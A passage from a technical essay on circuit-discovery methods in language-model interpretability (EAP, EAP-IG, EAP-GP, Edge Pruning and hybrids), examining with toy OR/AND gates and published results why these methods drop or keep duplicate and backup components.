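| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These scores match exact noising and denoising of single edges in every case. The OR inputs now add up to 2, twice their true joint effect. The overcount grows with more copies. In the earlier example, ten components contribute 0.2 each to a receiver that needs only 1.0. Each scores 0 at the clean point and 0.2 at the corrupted point, for a total of 2.0. Overcounting is the safer mistake if the aim is to avoid missing copies, but taking the gradient at the corrupted run misses the AND inputs.

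In some circuits, redundant inputs score 0 whether EAP takes the gradient on the clean run or the corrupted run. Suppose the OR gate feeds an AND gate that also needs a third input, w. In the clean run, the OR gate is flat, so x and y score 0. In the corrupted run, the OR gate responds to x and y, but they still score 0 because w is missing and the AND gate is flat. EAP finds w from the clean run but doesn't find x or y from either run.

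There is also some evidence that gradient estimates are less reliable in the denoising direction on real models. Kramár and colleagues found that their improved method did notably worse on IOI when they measured effects by denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. AND-like behaviour in the network is one possible explanation, but they didn't test it.

### Why plain EAP can't use KL divergence

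Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but with plain EAP it gives every edge a score of zero, duplicate or not. At the clean point nothing has changed yet, so the altered model's distribution q equals the full model's distribution p. The divergence is then at its minimum, where it has no slope. The formula shows this directly. If zᵢ is the logit of token i in the altered model, then

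∂KL/∂zᵢ = qᵢ − pᵢ

which is 0 for every token when q = p. ACDC doesn't have this problem because it actually removes the edge and measures how far the divergence has risen.

Syed and colleagues therefore used the metrics from earlier work on each task. They used the logit difference for IOI and for Docstring, in which the model fills in argument names. For Greater-Than, in which the model completes a range such as "from 1517 to 15" with a later year, they used the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. Unlike KL divergence, these metrics require someone to specify right and wrong answers.

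A metric such as probability can also saturate. If the model gives John a probability of 0.99 and Mary 0.01, the logit difference is 4.6. Reducing that difference to zero lowers John's probability by 0.49, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.05. Using the logit difference as the metric avoids this problem because it is linear in the logits.

### How closely the scores follow real patching

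Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patching only on Docstring, because they considered that exact patching would take too much compute on the GPT-2 small tasks. The correlation was fairly weak, with an R² of 0.27, so a linear fit between the two sets of scores accounts for 27% of the variation in either one.

The best-fit line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are. That seems doubtful. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope times the slope with the axes swapped equals R², which is 0.27 here. The swapped slope would therefore be 0.27 / 0.531 ≈ 0.51, and by the same reasoning EAP would make effects look about half as large as they are. Slopes near one half in both directions mean that the two sets of scores have similar spread and are weakly correlated.

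They did find individual edges that EAP overestimated. When they moved such an edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric rose steeply and then leveled off, so a straight line with the slope at the clean end overshot the actual change. All the edges they examined this way started at the model's embeddings. Saturation at the clean point causes EAP to underestimate an edge instead, because the curve starts flat and changes later.

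Scores this inaccurate can still give useful circuits because EAP uses them only to choose the top k edges. For example, if four edges have true effects of 3, 2, 0.1 and 0.05, and EAP estimates 1.2, 4.5, 0.15 and 0.02, the R² is only about 0.31 and the two largest edges are in the wrong order, but the top two are still correct. When most edges do almost nothing and a few do a lot, large errors in the estimated sizes often don't change which edges are selected.

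In Zhang and Wang's measurements of attention heads on a factual recall task in Google's Gemma-2-2B, the average error for the five most important heads was 52% of the range of true effects. Yet the rank correlation over all heads was 0.72, the highest they report. The lowest was 0.35, in Pythia-410M.

Scoring errors matter most near the cutoff. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang used the 20 heads with the largest exact effects as the correct answer, and the top 20 by gradient score included 19 of them. The missing one was head 11 in layer 4, whose gradient score was too low by a factor of 4.4, which moved it from 7th place to 27th.

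None of these comparisons can reveal a missing duplicate, because they all use exact patching of single components as the standard. An EAP score of 0 for an OR input counts as a perfect estimate. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of exact patching, which gives a component less weight when later components compensate for its loss.

Checking whether known duplicates score low is only slightly more informative. When Syed and colleagues grouped the IOI scores by the class of head each edge starts from, the scores for Previous Token, Duplicate Token, Induction and S-Inhibition Heads were centred on zero. Chen and colleagues found some of their OR gates among these heads. But a group centred on zero can still contain large positive and negative scores, and most of a head's edges lead to receivers unrelated to the task.

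Cancellation can also produce low scores. A component may raise the metric by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total shrinks to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found misses in Pythia-12B that fit this pattern. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, found that scores of opposite sign at different token positions can cancel when an algorithm adds them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, taking absolute values before adding changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% from changing only the sample of prompts.

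## Does averaging gradients along a path bring the duplicates back?

EAP gives both inputs of an OR gate a score of zero because it takes its gradient in the clean run, where the gate is flat. Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. The gate usually has a slope at some of these points, so both duplicates can score above zero. This works only because EAP-IG moves the duplicates at the same time, and it works less well as the number of duplicates grows.

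### How EAP-IG scores an edge

The idea comes from integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017 for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Nobody can write a prompt that is 40% "John" and 60% "Sally", but it's easy to mix the two embeddings in that proportion and run the model on the result. Let z be the embeddings of the clean prompt and z′ those of the corrupted prompt. The score of the edge from u to v is

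score(u → v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gᵥ(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1, …, m

Here aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs in the clean and corrupted runs, and gᵥ is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on the mixed embeddings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store every component's output.
2. For each of the m mixtures, run the model forwards and backwards and store the gradient at every component's input.
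3. Average the m gradients for each component.
4. For each edge, multiply the receiver's average gradient by the change in the sender's output.

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, so the mixtures are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 of the way from corrupted to clean. These include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one. With m = 1, the method is plain EAP.

Unlike plain EAP, EAP-IG can use KL divergence as its metric, because the gradient of the divergence isn't zero at the other four points.

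Hanna and colleagues build a circuit by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. They then delete any component left without inputs or outputs.

### Moving the copies together

Suppose the two inputs to the OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) rise in step with the mixture, so that x = y = α. The gate's output is then 2α until α reaches 0.5, and 1 after that. The slope for each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Each input therefore scores the average, 0.5, ignoring the sign, and the two scores add up to the gate's full effect of 1.

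If only x moves and y stays at its clean value of 1, the output is 1 at every point, so the slope is always 0 and x scores 0 no matter how many points there are. Averaging the slope along an edge's own path gives the exact effect of patching that edge, which is zero for an exact duplicate.

So averaging along a single edge's path removes linearisation error but not one-at-a-time error. Moving all the inputs together reduces both. The difference shows up in the three cases from the previous section, where a receiver computes 1 − ReLU(1 − s) from the sum s of its inputs:

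| Inputs in the clean run | EAP score of each edge | Path average, one edge moves | Path average, all edges move |
|---|---|---|---|
| one edge that carries 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| two edges that carry 0.8 each | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| two edges that carry 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Hanna and colleagues mix the input embeddings, so every component shifts at once. Other papers often describe the method differently. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on editing what language models know, says EAP-IG overcomes saturation, but its formula moves only the activation on the edge being scored. That formula gives a score of zero on an OR gate. The code behind such papers may still mix embeddings, so finding out how duplicates were handled requires checking the code.

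Hanna and colleagues also compared their method with two variants that interpolate internal activations. Marks and colleagues (2024) mix the clean and corrupted outputs of components one stage of the model at a time, so all the heads in a layer change together while the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt. By the arithmetic above, duplicates in the same layer would score 0.5 each, and duplicates in different layers would score 0 if neither feeds the other. The AutoCircuit software of Miller and colleagues (2024) mixes every component's output in a single pass, so duplicates change together even in different layers. But a late component then receives inputs that are already partly corrupted, and the software corrupts its output further. Across six tasks, the embedding version did about as well as the slower variant by Marks and colleagues. It did better than AutoCircuit's variant on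 every task except IOI.

When embeddings are mixed, they change linearly along the path, but the outputs of the heads inside the model may not. Suppose both duplicates switch on abruptly when the mixture is 10% clean. The gate then responds to them for only a tenth of the path, so each scores 0.1. If they switch on at 90%, each scores 0.9. Their joint effect is 1 in both cases, but their scores add up to 0.2 in the first and 1.8 in the second.

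*CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for circuit discovery, claims that EAP-IG satisfies the "completeness" axiom of integrated gradients. The axiom requires the scores to add up to the total change in the output, and is unrelated to whether a circuit is complete. It holds when the scored quantities move in a straight line, but the outputs of heads may not move this way, so EAP-IG may not always satisfy it.

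### More copies, smaller scores

Suppose n copies each carry 1 into the same receiver. If they rise together, the receiver saturates at α = 1/n, so each copy scores 1/n. These scores still add up to 1, but the algorithm compares each edge with the cutoff separately. With ten copies and a cutoff of 0.15, each copy scores 0.1 and the algorithm prunes all ten, whereas ACDC would have kept one. An unrelated edge with an effect of 0.2 would stay, though that is a fifth of the copies' combined effect.

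Using only a few points makes this worse. The table gives each copy's score under the exact average, EAP-IG with five points, and a simpler baseline that averages only the gradients in the clean and corrupted runs.

| Number of copies | Exact average | EAP-IG, five points | Clean–corrupted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
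| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

With two copies, the slope is 1 at the points 0.2 and 0.4 but 0 at the other three, so it averages 0.4. With ten copies, the receiver saturates at 0.1, before the first point, so every copy scores 0, just as in plain EAP. In this example, EAP-IG needs more than n steps to give n copies a nonzero score.

The clean–corrupted average doesn't have this problem, because in the corrupted run all the copies are off and the receiver responds to each of them. Instead it overcounts, giving ten copies scores that add up to 5. Hanna and colleagues found this baseline surprisingly strong, and EAP-IG beat it only on subject–verb agreement. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) adopted it as a substitute that takes less compute.

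Some duplicates also show up only at the intermediate points. One example is the OR gate from the previous section when it feeds an AND gate along with a third input, w. As all three inputs rise together, the OR gate outputs 2α until it saturates at α = 1/2, and the AND gate starts to respond when 2α + α exceeds 1, at α = 1/3. Between these two values, x and y each have a slope of 1, so they score 1/6 each, while w scores 2/3. EAP-IG with five points has only one in this window, at 0.4, and gives x and y 0.2 each.

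Hanna and colleagues ran EAP-IG with 2 to 50 steps on three tasks, and beyond two steps the circuits were about equally faithful. This is weak evidence that five points would not miss a large group of duplicates that mattered on these tasks. If a group of five or more exact copies had mattered, I would expect 50 steps to recover it and improve the circuit, but scores of 1/n might fall below the cutoff even with 50 steps.

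### The same score for different gates

Even when EAP-IG keeps both duplicates, you can't tell from the scores that they are duplicates. For the AND gate ReLU(x + y − 1), the slope with respect to each input is 0 over the first half of the joint path and 1 over the second, so it also averages 0.5. For an additive pair, 0.5x + 0.5y, the slope is 0.5 throughout.

| Pair | Exact average for each input | EAP-IG, five points | Effect of corrupting one input |
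|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The small differences in the five-point column arise because the points are skewed towards the clean end. If two edges each score 0.5, their scores don't show whether removing one would do nothing, halve the output or destroy it.

Circuits based on exact single-edge patching show what EAP would achieve without approximation error, but not what EAP-IG would, although Hanna and colleagues treat them as showing both. With more steps, EAP-IG's score for an OR input approaches 0.5, while the exact effect of patching that input is 0.

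EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching scores on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was generally closer only for the top 50 or so edges. Some of EAP-IG's disagreement with exact patching might come from duplicates that it rightly scores above zero, but this comparison can't separate them from ordinary errors.

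### Are the circuits more faithful?

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits, mostly with 30 to 1,000 edges, on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scaled faithfulness so that 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 means it does no better than the full model does when given corrupted prompts.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| IOI | EAP and EAP-IG both level off near 0.6, while exact patching quickly passes 0.8 |
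| Gender bias ("The nurse said that" → "she") | both exceed 0.8, slightly behind exact patching up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG leads by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Capital–country ("Tirana, the capital of" → "Albania") | EAP-IG leads by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Subject–verb agreement | EAP's circuits fail completely until 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's don't |
| Hypernymy ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") | at 2,000 edges, EAP is about halfway, while EAP-IG with KL divergence is fully faithful |

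In two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG also did better wherever the methods clearly differed.

EAP-IG is therefore the better method on most of these tasks, but the gains don't show that it recovers duplicates. On subject–verb agreement, for example, much of EAP's trouble came from one essential edge unrelated to redundancy. On IOI, which has the best-documented redundancy of the six tasks, EAP-IG did no better than EAP. Exact patching beat both, even though it scores exact duplicates at zero. This may be because the Name Mover Heads' contributions add up rather than duplicate each other, as Chen and colleagues found.

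Faithfulness is also a poor test of whether the duplicates are back, because a circuit stays faithful as long as it includes one copy. A circuit can also score high because it omits components that work against the right answer. Hanna and colleagues raise this possibility for hypernymy, where EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than both circuits based on exact patching.

### Choosing a path that avoids flat regions

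A straight path can spend much of its length where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined an edge on the IOI task and found that the gradient was nearly zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, also called EAP-GP, lets the model's own gradients determine the path:

1. Start at the clean activation.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
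3. Move the activation a step of fixed length in the direction that reduces this distance fastest.
4. After five steps, average the gradient of the loss over the points visited and multiply by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

EAP-GP averages gradients along a path to reduce linearisation error, but this doesn't guarantee an exact result even for one edge. Its five fixed-length steps may not end at the corrupted activation. It also multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, whereas the general formula for a curved path weights each gradient by the direction of travel at that point.

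EAP-GP has no direction to follow on the toy OR gate. As written, its formula changes one activation and keeps the rest clean, so changing x has no effect on the output while y is on. Moving x and y together wouldn't help, because the path starts at the clean point, where the gate is flat in every direction. In a language model, the software presumably uses one path for many edges, since separate paths for 32,491 edges would take far longer than the reported run times. Other parts of the model could then give the shared path a direction and move the duplicates out of the flat region. So EAP-GP might reduce one-at-a-time error in practice, but only as a side effect of sharing a path.

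Zhang and colleagues report these faithfulness scores, in percent, for GPT-2 small circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges:

| Task | EAP | EAP-IG | EAP-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 57 | 62 | 80 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 76 | 85 | 96 |
| Gender bias | 90 | 91 | 91 |
| Capital–country | 61 | 92 | 94 |
| Hypernymy | 46 | 56 | 67 |
| Greater-Than | 96 | 99 | 99 |

The IOI gain is the largest, but it depends heavily on the size of the circuit. With 1.9% of the edges, EAP-IG and EAP-GP both scored about 65%, and with 1% EAP-IG was slightly ahead. In GPT-2 XL, EAP-GP's lead on IOI never reached 3 percentage points. The gains on hypernymy were more consistent, with EAP-GP ahead at every size in all three models tested. On Greater-Than, two tables in the paper give conflicting results about which method did better at the same sparsity, so I wouldn't draw conclusions from the small differences there.

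EAP-GP took 233 seconds on IOI, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP. *CircuitKIT* puts EAP-GP's compute at only about twice that of EAP-IG for the same number of steps, so the gap may depend on the implementation.

### Attention saturation and cancellation

AtP*, from Kramár and colleagues, still takes the gradient at the clean point and fixes two problems. It fixes one by using the exact softmax from the previous section, which reduces linearisation error but not one-at-a-time error.

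The other repair, GradDrop, deals with components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. It blocks the gradient through each of the model's L layers in turn, recomputing every component's score each time. It then adds up the absolute values of each component's scores and divides by L − 1, because a component always scores zero when its own layer is blocked.

The component from the previous section had a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, and its estimated total was only 0.01. If the model has 12 layers and the indirect effect passes through just one, blocking that layer gives 1.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other ten gives 0.01. The new score is (1.0 + 0 + 10 × 0.01) / 11 = 0.1, so the algorithm is much less likely to miss the component.

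In Pythia-12B, GradDrop recovered neurons whose direct effects were 5 and 12 times their total effects. It helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

GradDrop doesn't recover an input to a saturated OR gate, because the gradient through the gate is already zero and blocking layers only removes parts of the gradient. It may help when a later component compensates for an earlier one, because one of its estimates blocks the gradient through the compensating layer. Kramár and colleagues expect this to make missing the earlier component somewhat less likely. If so, GradDrop would also reduce some of the error that comes from testing components one at a time.

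Kramár and colleagues recommend running a check after AtP* that is more promising for finding duplicates. It corrupts random subsets of components, including each component with probability p, and compares the average effect of subsets with and without a given component. In the OR gate, corrupting x matters only if y is also corrupted, so the estimate for x is p rather than 0. They treat such interaction effects as bias because they want to estimate the effect of patching one component alone, but this bias is useful for finding duplicates. It shrinks quickly with more copies. When p is 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 for each of two copies, but only 0.01 for each of three.

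### Replacing the gradient

Other recent methods don't average over a path. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses both EAP-IG and one such method, relevance patching (RelP), which Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025. RelP replaces the gradient with a relevance signal that passes credit backwards from the output and keeps the total credit the same from one layer to the next. It needs only one backward pass.

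RelP conserves credit, but whether this protects duplicates on the OR gate depends on how the network implements the gate. A common rule for passing relevance through a function uses the ratio of the function's output to its input. If the receiver is a single function that outputs the smaller of s and 1, two active copies give an input of 2 and an output of 1, so the ratio is 0.5 and each copy scores 0.5. If the network instead computes the same result as 1 − ReLU(1 − s), the ReLU outputs 0, all the credit goes to the constant 1, and both copies score 0. RelP can therefore correct both errors in the first version of the gate, but it corrects neither in the second.

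In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collect gradients with respect to the model's weights over paraphrases of the same prompt, without using corrupted prompts. They then rank heads and MLPs by how much each contributes to the main directions these gradients share. The rankings match or beat those of EAP-IG on several tasks. But if an OR gate is saturated on every paraphrase, it passes no gradient back to either duplicate's weights, so both errors remain.

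Components still need to be tested together, even with a better gradient score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses EAP-IG for its main circuits and EAP-GP in a pilot. It then removes possible substitutes to see whether components that looked weak become necessary.

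## Do learned masks and combined methods keep duplicates?

ACDC tests edges in sequence, and gradient methods score each edge separately. A third approach trains masks for all the edges together until a small set of edges reproduces the model's output. Subnetwork Probing did this with components. Unlike EAP, this approach doesn't drop both duplicates, but its penalty on circuit size still removes one of them, as it did for Subnetwork Probing on the toy OR gate.

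### How Edge Pruning learns a circuit

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, introduced the version that most later work uses. The model's own weights stay fixed. The edge from component j to component i has a mask z between 0 and 1, and i receives the mixture

z · yⱼ + (1 − z) · ỹⱼ

where yⱼ is j's current output on the clean prompt and ỹⱼ is its output in the corrupted run. A mask of 1 leaves the edge intact, a mask of 0 patches it fully, and a mask of 0.3 passes on 30% of the clean value and 70% of the corrupted one. To give each receiver its own mixture, Edge Pruning has to store all the outputs separately instead of adding them into one residual stream, which takes extra memory.

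Training minimises the KL divergence between the full model and the masked model, plus a penalty for the number of edges kept. This number is hard to minimise by gradient descent because it jumps when an edge goes from kept to removed. Edge Pruning solves this with the hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, designed for shrinking networks. Training adjusts one setting per edge, and the setting controls a random draw:

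1. Draw a number s between 0 and 1. The higher the setting, the more likely s is to be close to 1.
2. Stretch it to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 by computing 1.2s − 0.1.
3. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and then 0, while a draw of 0.5 stays at 0.5. Masks can therefore be exactly 0 or 1, but the probability of each changes smoothly with the setting. The penalty is the probability that the mask is not 0, so gradient descent can reduce it.

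Louizos and colleagues add a fixed penalty λ (lambda) for each open mask. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of edges to remove and let the penalty adjust during training. In their GPT-2 experiments, the target rises gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. Some of their targets exceed 1, which training can't reach because it would mean removing more than all the edges, but such targets keep pushing training towards smaller circuits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) also allows targets above 1, so it reports how many edges each circuit actually kept.

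### The cheapest circuit has one copy

Take the OR gate from the ACDC example, where losing the gate costs a KL divergence of 0.37, and charge λ for each input.

| Inputs kept | KL divergence | Penalty | Total if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0 | 2λ | 0.10 |
| one | 0 | λ | 0.05 |
| neither | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Keeping one input minimizes the objective when λ is between 0 and 0.37, and losing the gate minimizes it above 0.37. Keeping both inputs is not optimal at any positive λ. The same is true of an adjustable penalty as long as it stays positive. If the target is so loose that the circuit has room for spare edges, the second copy may survive, but so may an irrelevant edge.

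Keeping an AND gate requires both of its inputs, which adds a penalty of 2λ. If λ is 0.2, the penalty is 0.40, so the circuit with the lowest total loss drops both AND inputs, while it still keeps one OR input at a penalty of 0.20. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found far fewer AND and OR edges than ADDER edges with Edge Pruning. They point out that each AND edge accounts for only part of its gate's effect, which makes it easier to prune.

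The two OR inputs are equally good, so something other than their usefulness has to decide which one stays. Suppose that each mask is either fully open or fully closed, and that x is open with probability p and y with probability q. The gate fails only when both are closed, so the expected total is

0.37(1 − p)(1 − q) + λ(p + q)

The slope with respect to p is λ − 0.37(1 − q). With λ at 0.05, training raises p when q is below about 0.86 and lowers p when q is above it. The value of p affects q in the same way. If p starts at 0.90 and q at 0.88, both fall at first, but q falls faster because p is higher. Once q drops below 0.86, p starts to rise again, and training ends with p at 1 and q at 0 because p started 0.02 higher.

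Chen and colleagues saw this in their toy transformers, where Edge Pruning found both inputs of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of the OR gate. The starting values of the masks determined which one. In a real run, the random draws can also affect which copy is kept, so the result may vary with the seed.

Learned masks therefore treat exact duplicates the same way ACDC does, even though training takes both copies into account throughout. Users don't have to choose a search order, but as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out, they do have to choose a sparsity weight, a learning rate and an initialisation.

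Optimising the masks jointly can also help with the opposite fault, keeping components the circuit doesn't need. ACDC keeps both of the cancelling components in Niels and Iván's example, but removing the pair lowers the penalty by 2λ without changing the output, so the best circuit under the mask objective contains neither. Training may still fail to find this circuit because random draws often close one mask while the other is open, which makes both components look necessary.

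### Half-open masks and rounding

During training, the masked model can use fractions of edges. If both inputs to the OR gate have a mask of 0.5, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 0.5 − 0.5) = 1, which matches the full model exactly. But a circuit must consist of whole edges, so Edge Pruning rounds every mask to 0 or 1 at the end.

| Masks before rounding | Threshold | Copies kept | Gate output |
|---|---|---|---|
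| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | two | 1 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.5 | one | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.6 | none | 0 |
| 0.34, 0.34 and 0.34 | 0.5 | none | 0 |

Rounding can therefore keep both copies or break a gate that worked perfectly in training. Bhaskar and colleagues choose the threshold, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the share of edges kept equals the average mask. Two copies with masks of 0.5 add enough to the total to keep one edge, but an unrelated edge with a mask of 0.6 would be kept before either of them.

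The random draws make this outcome less likely. If two masks are each 0.5 on average, their draws add up to less than 1 nearly half the time, and the gate then loses some of its output. Training can avoid that loss by making one mask reliably 1. The penalty also favours this solution. It depends on how often each mask is open at all, so two masks that are usually half open are penalised more than one that is always fully open.

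### Edge Pruning against ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 small. These are their results for IOI prompts from 30 sentence templates, with about 96.6% of the edges removed:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

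Edge Pruning takes about the same time in both cases because it runs the same number of training steps. Its IOI circuit at 98.8% sparsity was as faithful as ACDC's at 96.8%, with less than half as many edges. It also performed clearly better on Greater-Than. On a single-template version of IOI and on a gendered pronoun task, the methods performed similarly until the circuits became very small.

Duplicates can't easily explain the lead over ACDC, because both methods keep one copy and one copy is enough for faithfulness. They could account for some of the lead over EAP, which loses gates whose inputs are all duplicates. The IOI results don't separate this loss from EAP's other errors.

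Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two transformers compiled by Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into transformer weights. One program computes the proportion of x's seen so far in a sequence, and the other reverses a list. Compiled models are useful because the correct circuit is known in advance. But one circuit has a single attention head and the other has two heads in different layers, so these results don't show what happens to duplicate heads in the same layer. Edge Pruning also needed some tuning on the list-reversing model, since it was easy to apply too much or too little pressure to remove edges.

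Edge Pruning scales to much larger models than ACDC can handle. In CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model with 3.87 million edges, it found a circuit of 1,041 edges for evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". The circuit's accuracy was 79.25%, compared with 82% for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit this small can nearly match the model's accuracy while omitting any number of duplicate components.

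One check by Bhaskar and colleagues bears more directly on missing copies. They removed each circuit edge in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the effects. If a circuit has lost an exact duplicate, removing the surviving copy should damage the circuit considerably but leave the full model unaffected. They found edges that mattered only in the circuit, and suggest missed backups as one explanation, but removing these edges did much less damage than removing edges that mattered in both. This suggests that few single edges had a perfect substitute that the circuit lacked. It is weaker evidence about duplicate heads, because a head's influence is spread over many edges and removing one may do little in either case.

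### Paying for the second copy

The objective removes the second copy, so changing the objective can restore it. DiscoGP, the method in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), can learn masks for the model's weights as well as its edges, and it adds a completeness loss to the objective. This loss is computed on what remains of the model after the circuit is removed, and it is lowest when the remainder gives every possible answer the same probability.

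In the OR example, suppose the circuit keeps only x. The remainder still contains y and gives John a probability of 0.9, so the completeness loss is −½(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) ≈ 1.20. If the circuit keeps both inputs, the remainder gives each name 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Keeping the second copy now lowers the loss by 0.51, multiplied by the user's weight for this term. With a weight of 1 and a λ of 0.05, keeping both gives the lowest total loss.

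The completeness loss has the same weakness as the test of removing the circuit from the model. If the circuit contains an upstream component that both copies depend on, adding the second copy does not lower the loss.

On IOI, the added term did not visibly improve completeness. After Yu and colleagues removed the circuit from GPT-2 small, accuracy was 57.5% for the version of DiscoGP that masks only edges and 50.6% for ACDC. Guessing between the two names gives 50%. On a syntactic agreement task, accuracy was 21.0% for DiscoGP and 54.6% for ACDC, which favours DiscoGP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ACDC, because Yu and colleagues delete edges by setting them to zero, while ACDC chose its circuits using corrupted values.

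### Filtering with EAP before pruning

Edge Pruning is slow and EAP is fast, so one way to combine them is to let EAP discard most edges and then train masks only on the rest. Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) call their version HAP in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*.

Filtering edges with EAP before running Edge Pruning can do worse with duplicates than Edge Pruning alone. EAP scores both inputs of the OR gate at 0, so a filter that removes the lowest-scoring edges removes both. The second stage has no mask for either input, so it can't restore them. Edge Pruning would have kept one copy if it had started from the full graph. A cutoff that keeps more edges helps only with copies that score slightly above zero.

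Gu and colleagues tested HAP on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of the edges removed:

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 69.8% | 3.13 | not reported | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 77.2% | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 s |
| HAP | 75.9% | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 s |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and was about as faithful. At high sparsity, EAP alone missed some of the four S-Inhibition Heads, while HAP kept all four. The HAP paper describes these heads as cooperative, meaning that each has a low individual score although the task depends on them together, and credits the lenient filter for preserving them.

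Partial redundancy fits the low scores better than cooperation through an AND gate, since EAP rates AND inputs highly in the clean run. Chen and colleagues found several S-Inhibition Heads feeding a Backup Name Mover Head through an OR gate. The S-Inhibition Heads still scored high enough to pass a lenient filter, so their survival doesn't show that HAP would keep exact duplicates. The result also comes from one task and one model, and Gu and colleagues hadn't tuned the cutoff.

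However, an appendix to their paper describes using the EAP scores to set the masks' starting values. A low starting value is much less harmful than a filter. In the OR example, if p and q start at 0.10 and 0.08, both are far below 0.86, so training raises them until it settles on one copy. The starting value mustn't be too low, though, because a mask drawn as exactly 0 passes back no gradient.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, use EAP-IG scores only to set starting values, not to filter edges. They rank the edges in each layer by score, convert the ranks into starting probabilities, and run Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps. EAP-IG provides better starting values than EAP because it can give both duplicates a positive score, but the mask objective still removes one of them.

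Across three combinations of model and task, this raised their average circuit performance ratio from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.75. A ratio of 1 means that the circuits do as well as the full model on average, so these circuits did better, possibly because they omitted components that work against the right answer. A separate measure of how closely the circuits match the model got slightly worse, from 0.03 to 0.04. Including a second copy of a component doesn't improve either score. Mondorf and colleagues also tried merging the scores of several methods, and the average worked better than the maximum. The maximum keeps an edge if any method rates it highly, so it would be the better choice for keeping duplicates.

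## What happens to backups that act only when another component fails?

The duplicates in the examples so far output the same signal whether or not the other copies are present. A backup, by contrast, changes its output when a researcher removes the primary, which is the component it can replace.

In a small example model, the primary component x outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The backup B receives a signal u from the prompt, which has the same value as x in both runs. The primary inhibits B, which outputs ReLU(u − 2x), and the model outputs x + B. In the clean run, B outputs ReLU(1 − 2) = 0, so the model's output of 1 comes entirely from x. Without x, B outputs ReLU(1) = 1, and the model still outputs 1.

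| Second component | Its output with the primary in place | Its output without the primary | Why the model's output stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| duplicate in an OR gate | 1 | 1 | the receiver already had more than it needed |
| backup | 0 | 1 | the backup's output rises |

### How the Backup Name Movers came to light

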